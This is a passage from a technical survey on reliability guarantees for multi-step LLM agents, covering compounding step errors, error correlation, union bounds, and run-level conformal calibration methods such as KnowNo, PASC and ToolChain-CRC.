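An agent's stated confidence generally doesn't equal one minus the hazard. To state the hazard, the agent would have to assume that every earlier step had gone right, and it usually can't tell whether that is true. For example, an agent that has searched for flights on the wrong Friday still sees an ordinary list of flights.

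Hazards late in a run are also hard to estimate from data, because only runs that have not yet failed can be used. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded runs and the hazard is always 5%. All 1,000 runs inform the estimate for step 1, which has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. About 380 runs are still free of failures before step 20, and only about 80 before step 50. The standard error at step 50 is 2.4 points, about half the hazard. Each step used in an estimate also needs a label that says whether it succeeded.

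Lin and colleagues derive how far the overall success rate pₜ of step t can differ from 1 − λₜ, its success rate after a clean start. Let Rₜ₋₁ be the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₜ the correlation between that event and success at step t. Then

(1 − λₜ) − pₜ = ρₜ √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)) √((1 − Rₜ₋₁)/Rₜ₋₁).

The last factor grows as clean runs become rare. With pₜ = 95% and a weak correlation of 0.1, the difference is 0.7 percentage points when 90% of runs are still clean and 4.4 points when only 20% are. Multiplying ordinary step success rates can therefore give a nearly correct result for a short run but be far off for a long one.

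### Measured coupling in ALFWorld

There is little direct evidence on how strongly the steps of real agents depend on each other. Lin and colleagues measured this in their ALFWorld runs, where the simulator lets them judge every step. Qwen3.5-9B played each of 134 games about four times, and Llama-3.1-8B about three times. They compared runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not look like dependence between steps. The table shows the correlation between success at a step and a clean run up to that point, under three definitions of a successful step.

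| A step succeeds if the agent | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| chooses an action the simulator allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| moves closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All the correlations are positive, though the 95% interval for Llama's correlation of 0.021 includes zero. The definition of success affects them more than the choice of model does. Under the most lenient definition, almost every step succeeds (96% of Llama's), which leaves little variation to correlate.

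Even Qwen's small correlation of 0.035 had a visible effect over long runs. Multiplying the step success rates gives an estimate that 49% of runs would have no wrong steps by step 20, but 62% had none. At step 50, the estimate was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The estimates were too low, as the theory predicts for positive correlation. A developer could in principle use the theory to bound this error, but the bound was 23 percentage points at step 20 and 76 at step 50, so it is of little use for long runs.

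Agents' multiplied confidences often come out too high, even though multiplying true step rates gives results that are too low. The main reason is that the individual confidences are too high to begin with. If an agent states 95% confidence for steps that succeed 80% of the time, the gap is 15 points for one step. Over four independent steps, the product of the agent's confidences is 81% and the true success rate is 41%, a gap of 40 points.

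Lin and colleagues found a pattern like this when a model answered chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. Errors within a chain were measurably correlated in only one of four conditions, where the model answered mathematics questions in a shared context. Even there, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the error of the product, while dependence shifted it by only 0.048. Steps in a chain of unrelated questions have few ways to affect each other, so this comparison probably understates the role of dependence in real agents.

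An agent's confidence in its steps and its confidence in the whole run can even be wrong in opposite directions. In the last ten of its 50 steps in ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence in its individual actions was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole run was 42 points too high. Applying a correction learned from one to the other would increase the error.

### When the agent can repair a failed step

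Everything so far assumes that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. The ALFWorld results violate this assumption in both directions. About 10% of Qwen's runs that included a step away from the goal still succeeded, and nearly 70 of its 311 runs without such a step failed. An agent can use up its 50 steps without ever moving away from the goal, for instance by opening cupboards that it doesn't need.

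*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A rule that required every step to succeed would have counted all of those runs as failures. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

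The value of retrying depends on how many failures the agent notices. Suppose that of every 100 attempts at a step, 90 succeed, 8 fail with an error message, and 2 fail unnoticed. If the agent repeats the step after every error message, and each attempt has the same chances, the step eventually succeeds with probability 90/92, or 97.8%. A run of twenty such steps succeeds 64% of the time, compared with 12% without retries. If instead 2 attempts fail with an error message and 8 fail unnoticed, the agent is just as accurate on each attempt, but only 18% of its runs succeed, even with retries.

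*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole runs. It fits a Markov chain to recorded runs. In the chain, the agent moves between a few states, possibly returning to earlier ones, until it succeeds or fails, and the fitted chain gives the probability that it succeeds. The chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. According to the paper, the results are meaningful only if the recorded runs fit this assumption reasonably well. They may not fit it if the agent keeps acting on an early misreading that is not part of the state.

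A model by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, includes such a state. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided failure if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step. These rates are illustrative, but they show that better recovery can prevent many failures even if the agent makes errors at the same rate.

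Evidence on how well agents recover from errors is mixed. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that they lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Their sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. The high share of repaired runs in Zhao and colleagues' data suggests that coding agents recover fairly often.

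Recovery can work extremely well when each step is easy to check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Without correction, a system would need an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step to have an even chance of finishing a million steps. The paper's system divides the task into single moves and corrects errors at each move by voting. The puzzle suits this method well because it has two properties that most agent tasks lack: every move has a known right answer, and the error rate per move stays nearly constant as the puzzle grows.

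### Labelling whether success is still possible

Lin and colleagues suggest a definition of step success that always makes multiplication exact. Step t counts as a success if the run can still succeed afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do, even if the agent repairs mistakes along the way. In the second coin example, the first step now counts as a failure if it makes the second one fail, so a constant confidence of 50% is no longer calibrated for the first step.

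Nobody can observe this label while the run is under way. An agent that misreads "Friday" can still succeed, since it may still notice the mistake. Success becomes impossible once it pays for a non-refundable ticket on the wrong date, but the agent doesn't know then that the date is wrong. Estimating the label means estimating whether the run will succeed, which is the problem the step labels were supposed to simplify. In a test environment, developers can restart the agent many times from the same point and count successes, but this is expensive and rarely possible with real customers.

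Zhao and colleagues assigned a similar label by hand after the runs had ended. In each of 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the decisive error and "lock-in", the point after which the agent never recovered. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median time from that error to lock-in was one step. The first visible sign of failure typically came about ten steps after the decisive error. These labels describe what the agent did, and a better agent might have recovered from the same position.

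They then tested whether a language model could detect lock-in from the run so far. The model found 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's requirements. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in. A monitor like this can save the cost of continuing a hopeless run, but it rarely warns early enough to rescue one.

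### Splitting an error budget

For prediction sets there is a guarantee that doesn't require knowing how the steps depend on each other. If the set at step k misses the right answer with probability at most αₖ, then over K steps

P(at least one miss) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

This is the *union bound*, which holds because a run with several misses counts once on the left but once per miss on the right. To keep the miss rate for the whole run below α, a developer can use ordinary conformal prediction to calibrate each step to a miss rate of α/K.

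A step with a budget of αₖ needs at least 1/αₖ − 1 past cases before its threshold is finite, so a smaller budget requires more cases. The table applies this to a total budget of 10%.

| Steps | Budget per step | Past cases needed for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 2% | 49 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 499 |

For 20 steps, a developer needs at least 199 past runs with the right answer recorded at every step, or nearly 4,000 labels. With 199 runs, the threshold for each step is the largest of its 199 scores, so a single odd case determines it. If the model once gave the right flight a probability of only 2%, every flight with at least 2% enters the set. Such sets are often too large to act on, so the agent has to ask the customer.

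If misses are independent, the union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary. To keep the chance of at least one miss in a 20-step run at 10%, the bound allows a miss rate of 0.5% per step, when 0.525% would be enough. The bound is much too strict only when misses tend to fall in the same runs. If every step missed in exactly the same runs, each step could have a miss rate of 10%.

The error budget can be split unevenly, and in *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024) use past data to choose the split. Their system answers questions by following links in a database of facts and then checking the candidate answers with a language model, and it has three error rates to set. They test many combinations of these rates on past questions to see which keep the whole system's error below the target. The test corrects for the number of combinations tried,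 so with 95% confidence all the accepted ones meet the target. They then pick the accepted combination with the smallest answer sets. This method takes advantage of overlapping errors, but it requires past cases that have gone through the whole system.

### Testing the bound on a two-stage system

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested the union bound on a system that detects attacks on computer networks. In the first stage, a language model sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack. In the second, it identifies the attack as one of four variants. Li used six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two datasets, for 12 configurations in total, and gave each stage half of a 10% budget.

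The sets at both stages contained the right answer in 92.7% of cases on average, above the target of 90%. One configuration reached only 89.4%, which is within the normal variation between calibration samples. But coverage failed completely when Li moved classifiers from one dataset to the other.

Almost every prediction set held either one label or none. The models were so accurate that the threshold excluded some correct top answers, which left those sets empty. Following the most likely category from the first stage would have given slightly higher coverage, 94.3%, but without a guarantee.

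The correlation between misses at the two stages was close to zero for all six models on one dataset, and between 0.15 and 0.78 on the other. To find out why, Li paired one model's first stage with another's second stage. On the second dataset, the average correlation was 0.509 for mixed pairs and 0.513 when one model did both stages. The correlation disappeared when Li shuffled the cases between stages. It therefore comes from cases that are hard for all the models, and using a different model for each stage would not remove it.

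If two stages have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and both miss with probability q₁₂, the run's miss rate is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂. For given stage miss rates, more overlap therefore lowers the run's miss rate. If each stage misses 5% of the time and the misses have a correlation of 0.3, both stages miss in 1.7% of runs and the run's miss rate is 8.3%, compared with 10% from the union bound.

An operator who wants to rely on the lower number has to show that the stages' misses do overlap. Li compared two ways to show this using an audit, a set of further cases with known answers. The joint audit counts how often at least one stage misses and computes an upper confidence limit for that rate. The modular certificate suits systems whose parts come from different suppliers. It combines an upper limit for each stage's miss rate with a lower limit for their overlap, so its result is affected by the uncertainty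 in three estimates instead of one.

| Bound on the run's miss rate | Average over 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Union bound | 10.0% |
| Joint audit, 109 or 397 cases | 12.4% |
| Joint audit, 1,376 or 3,500 cases | 8.6% |
| Modular certificate, 1,376 or 3,500 cases | 9.9% |
| Measured miss rate | 7.3% |

With the large audit, the joint limit was 13.7% tighter than the union bound, while the modular certificate was only 0.6% tighter. With the small audit, the joint limit was looser than the union bound, which needs no audit. Even with the large audit, 5 of the 12 configurations still had a limit of about 10% or more. The audit limits apply to the particular systems that Li calibrated and tested, whereas the union bound holds on average over all the systems that the same procedure could have produced.

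Audits must be large because double misses, where both stages miss together, are rare. If they occur in one case out of 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. Li proves that no other method can do substantially better. Showing that the miss rate is below 10% is a separate and often harder task. The number of cases it requires grows with the inverse square of the safety margin.

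### Correlation built into the labels

The first version of Li's experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.30 in the final version. In the first version, the second stage had to name a standard attack technique, and a fixed table assigned one technique to each traffic category, so the second label was only a new name for the first. Li confirmed this in all 20,958 cases checked.

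The same thing happens whenever a detailed label determines a coarser one. Suppose an agent first chooses an airline and then a flight, and its set of airlines always includes the airline of every flight in its set of flights. If the right airline is missing, the right flight must be missing too. With miss rates of 4% for airlines and 5% for flights, the correlation between the two misses is 0.89, whatever the model has learned. High correlation between an agent's steps may therefore reflect only how the labels are defined. Subtracting the overlap gives an operator the correct rate of missing at least one of these two labels, but doesn't show how errors spread through the agent's work.

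### Three or more steps

With two steps, the miss rates and the correlation determine the run's miss rate. With three, they don't, even if the correlation of every pair is known exactly. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps misses half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08:

| Number of misses in a run | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
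| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |

At least one step misses in 73% of runs in case A and 96% in case B, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. Case B does worse than independence even though every pair of its steps is positively correlated. Positive correlation is guaranteed to help when a run has two steps, but for longer runs that guarantee requires a stronger kind of positive dependence that also involves groups of steps.

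For a run of more than two steps, adding up the steps' miss rates and subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower limit on the run's miss rate, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. For example, if three steps always miss together and do so 5% of the time, the calculation gives 15% − 3 × 5% = 0%, although the true rate is 5%.

The *spanning-tree bound* avoids this by subtracting fewer overlaps. Each step is drawn as a point, and K − 1 lines connect the K points without forming a loop. The bound is the sum of all the miss rates minus the overlap for each connected pair. In the example this gives 15% − 2 × 5% = 5%, which is exactly right.

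This works in general because the steps can be added one at a time, starting from any point and moving outwards along the lines. Each new step raises the run's miss rate only by the share of runs in which it misses and no step already added does. That share is at most the share in which the new step misses and the step it connects to does not, which is the new step's miss rate minus the overlap between the two. Every tree therefore gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the lowest one. For the two cases in the table, every tree gives 150% − 2 × 27% = 96%. This is the true rate in case B, so no better bound is possible from pairs alone.

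Li tested only two stages, so the experiments don't show how much the spanning-tree bound would gain in a longer chain. A chain of classifiers is also much simpler than an agent that chooses its own actions. Both of Li's stages read the same network data, their number and order are fixed, and each has one right answer that doesn't depend on earlier output. A booking agent may need five steps or fifteen, and the right action at step 6 depends on what it did at step 5. Developers could still apply the union bound if they limited the number of steps and defined a right answer for every situation the agent might reach. But an even split would then reserve part of the budget for steps that most runs never take, which is one reason later methods set budgets for runs that can stop early. For stages that developers can recalibrate together, Li recommends a single threshold for the whole run, so they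 don't have to split the budget.

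## Calibrating the whole run as one unit

The steps of one run depend on each other, but separate runs, such as bookings for two different customers, usually don't. Conformal prediction can therefore treat a complete run as a single case. Exchangeability then has to hold only between runs, no matter how each step depends on the earlier ones in its run.

This approach requires one score for the whole run, and the simplest choice is the score of its worst step. Let sₜ be the nonconformity score of the right action at step t. Then

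s(run) = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T).

If every step uses the same threshold q, all the prediction sets contain the right action exactly when s(run) ≤ q. Because run coverage depends on a single score, ordinary split conformal prediction can guarantee it.

### One threshold for every step

Suppose a developer has 99 past bookings with the right action recorded at every step, and wants run coverage of 90%. In one booking, the model gave the five right actions probabilities of 0.97, 0.88, 0.41, 0.93 and 0.99. The booking's score is 1 minus the lowest of these, or 0.59. The developer computes this score for all 99 bookings and takes the 90th smallest as q. If q is 0.85, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15 at each step of a new booking. With probability at least 90%, the kept actions include the right one at every step.

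Calibrating on the worst-step score takes far fewer runs than splitting an error budget with the union bound. For 20 steps and a 90% target, the union bound needs at least 199 past runs before its thresholds are finite, while the worst-step score needs nine. The worst-step score also benefits from overlapping misses, and nobody has to measure the overlap. If the same few bookings are hard at many steps, only those few have high scores.

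Calibrating the whole run as one unit does not always make the prediction sets smaller, though. If the steps are equally hard and their misses are independent, the union bound is nearly tight, and long runs need large sets under either method unless the model is very good.

The guarantee is also an average over runs of different lengths. Suppose each step misses 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, and half of all runs have 5 steps and half have 40. Run coverage is then 97.5% for short runs and 81.8% for long ones, which averages to about 90%.

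A single threshold works best when the scores of different steps are comparable. For example, the right flight among forty usually gets a lower probability than the right answer to a yes-or-no question. In a run with both kinds of step, the flight choices would largely determine the threshold q, and the yes-or-no steps would get larger prediction sets than they need. A developer can reduce this problem by rescaling the scores for each kind of step, provided the rescaling uses data other than the calibration runs.

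### KnowNo: a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to planners based on language models in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

At each step, KnowNo does the following:

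1. The language model reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and some worked examples. It proposes four different next actions, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidences.
3. KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
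4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, a person picks the right one, and supplies the action if the right option is E. If the right option is not among them, the person stops the robot.

The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long description of an action tends to score lower than a short one, whatever the action. The multiple-choice format avoids this problem because each answer is a letter, which is a single token.

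To set q, Ren and colleagues collect calibration scenarios and label the right option at every step. A scenario's score is one minus the model's lowest confidence in a right option across all steps. This score depends on the whole run, which isn't available in advance. But the lowest confidence is at least 1 − q exactly when the confidence at every step is. KnowNo can therefore construct each set when it reaches that step, using only the current input, and the sets together have the same coverage as sets constructed from the whole run.

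Ren and colleagues also account for the threshold varying with which scenarios happen to be in the calibration set. They want to be 99% sure that the threshold they deploy meets the target. With the 400 scenarios they typically use, they have to calibrate for about 80% to meet a 75% target.

### Why the robot's own actions don't break the guarantee

A robot's actions change what it sees next. If it puts a metal bowl in the microwave, the next scene may look unlike anything in the calibration data. KnowNo's guarantee still covers the whole run because Ren and colleagues build the calibration data only from what a robot sees when all its earlier actions were right. At each step, an annotator marks the right action, and the scenario continues as if the robot had taken it.

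For a new task, consider the sequence of scenes that the robot would see if it always acted correctly. This sequence is exchangeable with the calibration sequences, because none of them depends on what the robot really does. With probability at least 1 − α, the right action passes the threshold at every step of it. When that happens, the real run must follow the correct sequence:

- The robot starts in the first scene of the sequence, so its prediction set contains the right action.
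- If the set holds nothing else, the robot takes that action. If the set is larger, the person picks it.
- In both cases the robot has acted correctly, so it now sees the second scene of the sequence, and the argument repeats.

The robot stays on the correct path until the task is done, unless the right action falls below the threshold at some step. The robot may then do the wrong thing, or the person may stop it. The theory doesn't cover the scenes after that point, but it doesn't need to, because the right action falls below the threshold in at most a fraction α of tasks.

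The argument depends on the helper, whose answers always lead the robot to the same right actions. A different threshold therefore changes how often the robot asks, but the correct sequence of actions stays the same. A booking agent could lose this property if its questions and the customer's answers stay in the history given to the model, because the model would then receive inputs that are missing from the calibration data, even though every action so far was right.

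Many tasks also allow more than one right action. A booking agent may look up the customer's profile first or search for flights first. Ren and colleagues handle this by always taking the acceptable action the model is most confident in, which reduces a tree of valid plans to a single path. When the robot asks a person for help, that person must also choose the highest-ranked acceptable option, so KnowNo lists the options in order of confidence. If they pick a different acceptable option, the guarantee no longer applies.

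### The hardware test

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences. The simulated person liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the model's input included only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75%, and the arm completed 50 trials with KnowNo.

The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options from highest to lowest confidence until their total confidence exceeds a chosen level. It has no guarantee, so Ren and colleagues tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

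| Method | Correct plan | Task success | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target, but 50 trials are too few to confirm that it meets it. With 37 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%. A person helped in all but four of the trials, and this help roughly doubled the success rate from 38%, so the result is best read as a guarantee for the robot and its helper together.

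KnowNo's guarantee rests on three assumptions, which Ren and colleagues state. The person must answer truthfully, the text given to the model must describe all the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. Their single-step kitchen test shows how much the last two can matter. With a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. For a booking agent, the corresponding failures would be a customer who misremembers her dates, a search tool that leaves out a flight, and a payment that doesn't go through.

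*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) relaxes the assumption about execution. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned model of the world, and has a language model describe the results. A second model then chooses among the descriptions or picks "none of the above". If the prediction set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements.

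Yuan and colleagues keep the worst-step score but require the sets to include all acceptable options, not just one. They calibrated on 80 scenarios with two or three decisions each and tested on 40, with a target of 85%. In the ambiguous cases, asking for clarification raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration. Their guarantee now depends on whether the descriptions match what the movements would do, so an error in the predicted result can still lead to a wrong action.

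### What a weak model costs

The coverage guarantee holds for any model, but a weaker model requires more help. In the kitchen test, Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content. The rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, while the share of trials with help rose from 67% to 86%.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) gives a more extreme example. It calibrates the worst-step score on 400 missions in a small grid world, where an agent with six possible actions has to find and move objects. At a 95% target, the untuned Gemma3-1B model's prediction set contained all six actions at every step. Coverage was therefore perfect and every mission succeeded, but the model asked a person to choose the action every time.

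Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of steps where the agent needed help to 12.7%. Fine-tuning that also penalised wrong actions above the threshold reduced it to 9.7%. With that training, the agent finished about half of its missions without any help. At an 85% target, it needed help at 1% of steps and finished 92% of missions alone. Better models and training can therefore make run-level calibration practical, at least for short tasks with a few fixed actions.

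### PASC: the worst stage of a pipeline

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same score to pipelines, where a fixed series of models processes each input. Its construction is the same as KnowNo's, because the highest value of one minus the confidence equals one minus the lowest confidence. Kotte nevertheless writes that KnowNo does not handle joint coverage of several stages.

Kotte's pipeline finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it one of 18 types. PASC was calibrated on 1,000 samples and tested on 500, with a target of 90%. The results are averages over five random splits.

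| Method | All stages covered | Hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% threshold for each stage | 86.5% | 30% |
| Union bound | 93.4% | 67% |
| PASC | 96.4% | 82% |

The hardest fifth consists of the samples with the highest nonconformity scores at the first stage. The methods reject samples with high scores, so all the misses fall there, as expected. Every method covered all the samples in the other four fifths, so PASC's 82% follows from its overall coverage of 96.4% ((4 × 100% + 82%)/5) and is not separate evidence that PASC handles difficult text better.

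The overall figures don't fit the theory well either. When Kotte set the target to 80%, PASC covered 76.6% of samples, while the union bound covered 88.7%. Chance could partly explain PASC's shortfall, but other results suggest that the calibration and test samples came from somewhat different distributions. For the first stage alone, a 90% threshold covered 86.0% of the test samples. When Kotte pooled the two sets and reshuffled them, average coverage rose to 90.2%. One division of the error budget under the union bound also covered 83.4% of samples, although any valid division should have reached 90% on exchangeable data.

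At the 90% target, however, PASC's coverage was too high. Kotte's theorem gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which is 90.1% for 1,000 calibration samples, but the measured coverage was 96.4%. It was the same at a 95% target and did not vary between the five splits. Ties are a likely explanation, since the upper limit holds only if scores don't tie. If many samples share one score, the threshold can land on that score for both targets and admit all of those samples.

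PASC's three-point lead over the union bound may therefore come from how the scores happen to cluster. Kotte argues that PASC achieves this lead without larger prediction sets, because the average set size was 1.083 for every method. But the reported average equals the third stage's set size, so we can't tell from it whether the sets at the first two stages grew.

A more basic problem is that Kotte describes scores based on the model's own predictions, while a coverage guarantee requires the score of the right label. The first stage uses the probability of the predicted tag, the second the score of the top-ranked entry, and the third the highest probability among the types. With these scores, a sample counts as covered if the model was confident enough at every stage, whether or not it was right. For example, if the pipeline linked "Washington" to the state when the text meant the city, with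 a confidence of 0.99 at every stage, the error would count as covered.

The theorem still holds for such scores, but it then guarantees only how often the pipeline accepts its own output, not how often that output is correct. In Kotte's tests on other kinds of text, PASC had 100% coverage on both Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, but with such scores this means only that the models were confident enough about every sample.

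PASC's general construction remains sound if developers use the scores of the correct labels. The evidence for it comes only from this pipeline and simulated pipelines of up to six stages, and Kotte did not test an agent.

### ToolChain-CRC: accept the run or intervene

Agents that write free text or choose their own tools often have no short list of candidate actions, so prediction sets are hard to define for them. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) instead calibrates the decision to accept the result of the whole run or intervene. Intervening can mean declining to answer, searching again, using a safer tool or calling a person.

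Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, for example one minus the confidence that a retrieved document supports the answer. The method combines these into a score for the run,

S(run) = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

and accepts the run if S(run) is at most a threshold λ. Three steps with risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a run score of 0.32. If the step scores were correct probabilities of independent failures, this would be the probability of at least one failure. The guarantee doesn't need them to be, because calibration only uses the run score to rank runs. The formula does penalise length, however: twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each already give a score of 0.64.

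The threshold comes from conformal risk control. The loss is 1 if the agent accepts a run that failed and 0 otherwise, so it can only grow as λ rises. With n past runs, Opoku and Banahene choose the largest λ for which

(number of accepted failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 past runs and a target of 8%, the rule can accept up to seven failed runs. A developer would sort the runs by score and raise λ until just before an eighth failed run would be accepted. If the new run is exchangeable with the past ones, the probability that it fails and the agent accepts it is at most 8%. The 8% is a share of all runs, including those the agent rejects.

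Opoku and Banahene count a run as failed if an audit finds a failure at any step, even if the final answer is right. Zhao and colleagues found a repaired error in 71% of successful coding runs, and all of those runs could count as failures under this rule. A developer who cares only about the outcome can use the final result as the label instead, and the same proof applies.

### What a check of the final answer misses

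Opoku and Banahene count earlier failures because a final answer can look fine even if it rests on a bad search result. They prove that checking only the answer does not control this risk. Let A be 1 if the system accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if something failed earlier. The run fails if V or U is 1, so its failure indicator is V + (1 − V)U. Multiplying by A and taking averages gives

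P(accepted and failed) = E[AV] + E[A(1 − V)U].

A check of the final answer controls only the first term. The second term is the share of runs that the system accepts because the answer looks right, even though an earlier step failed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and the system accepts 900. In 50 of these, the confirmation shows the wrong flight. In another 70, the confirmation looks correct, but the agent chose the flight from an outdated price list. Checking only the final answer gives a risk of 5%, but the risk for the whole run is 12%.

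The proof is a counting argument, and it matters only if the earlier failures cause harm or the check can't detect every error in the answer. A score based on the final answer could still be useful. A developer could use it to decide which runs to accept but calibrate the threshold with labels for the whole run. Conformal risk control would then bound both terms together, because the labels determine which risk it controls. If the score contained little information about earlier failures, the system would have to intervene more often to stay within the bound.

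### How ToolChain-CRC performed

The main experiments test what happens after retrieval becomes less reliable and tasks get harder. The table shows the share of runs that were accepted but failed after this change, against a target of 8%. The fixed rule applies one threshold to the run score, and the full method also gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones.

| Experiment | Data | Final answer only | Fixed run rule | Full method |
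|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-chain simulation | Synthetic | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval and tool stress test | Synthetic | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval support | Public text, constructed retrieval | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answering | Public text, scripted agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| "Live" agent loop | Public text, fixed tools | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

The further tests are also synthetic. They repeat the simulations with 20 random seeds, vary the target and remove components. The public text comes from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In the live loop, a program retrieves a passage, sometimes calls a counting tool, checks whether the passage supports the answer, and then answers or intervenes. Opoku and Banahene did not use a commercial language model in any experiment, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a real language-model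 agent.

In the first four experiments, both run-level rules kept the risk well below the target, but the check of the final answer did not. Part of this success may come from the set-up of the retrieval experiment, where the risk score and the failure label both depend on whether the retrieved passage supports the answer, which makes failures easy to detect. The benefit is clearer in the question-answering experiment. A rule based only on retrieval had about the same risk as the fixed run rule (0.9% compared with 1.0%), but it intervened in 78% of runs, compared with 55% for the fixed run rule.

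The fixed run rule missed its target by a wide margin in the live loop, the hardest test. Even the rule based only on retrieval did better, at 14.5%. The result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes exchangeability, because the past and new runs were no longer exchangeable. It shows that calibrating whole runs does not by itself protect against changing conditions.

The full method met the target in the live loop, but it intervened on 86.4% of the tasks. That was reasonable here because retrieval failed in 91.4% of them, though an operator would still have had to handle almost all the work in some other way. ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm that can stop a run early, which has a different kind of guarantee.

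### The price of calibrating whole runs

Each run gives only one score, however many steps it has. A developer who labels 400 runs of 20 steps each has 8,000 labelled steps but only 400 scores. A target of 99% run coverage therefore requires at least 99 complete runs.

Labeling also takes time. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step scenarios, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones. That is only about 36 seconds per scenario, but the task was sorting three toys, which is easy to judge. Reviewing a long coding task would take much longer. The annotator also has to continue each run from the right action, which requires a test environment if the actions are expensive or hard to undo.

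An accept-or-intervene rule needs less labelling, because one label per run is enough if the loss depends only on the final outcome. Lin and colleagues used such labels to recalibrate an agent's forecasts on HotpotQA. With 25 labelled runs, calibration improved in about three quarters of their resamples, and with 200 it improved in almost all of them. More labels did not improve the ranking of runs.

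A new model, prompt or tool generally requires new calibration runs, because it changes the scores and often the runs themselves. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after they update the robot's movements. Methods that calibrate on the correct path can sometimes avoid part of this work. *CoFineLLM* repeatedly recomputes the threshold on the same 400 missions as fine-tuning changes the model. It can reuse the missions because the agent always has the same six actions, so the correct plans remain valid. With KnowNo, a new model may propose different options, which someone has to label again. For ToolChain-CRC, the agent produces the calibration runs, so a changed agent has to produce new ones.

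An operator may not notice that a calibration is no longer valid. Li points out that run coverage can't be observed during operation because nobody knows the right labels yet. The operator can see how often the system asks for help, but this rate doesn't measure coverage, and a model that becomes more confident in its errors may ask less often.

Li points out that the worst-stage score can be hard to use when a system's parts come from different suppliers. It requires the raw scores of every stage on the same calibration cases, but suppliers may provide only a pass or fail result, or scores on scales that are not comparable. Developers then have to rely on the union bound or on an audit of the finished system.

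## Guarantees that hold while the run is still going

ToolChain-CRC's accept-or-intervene rule applies only after a run has finished, which is too late if the agent has already paid for the wrong flight. An operator could instead check the run after every step and stop it as soon as it looks likely to fail, but each check adds to the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded.

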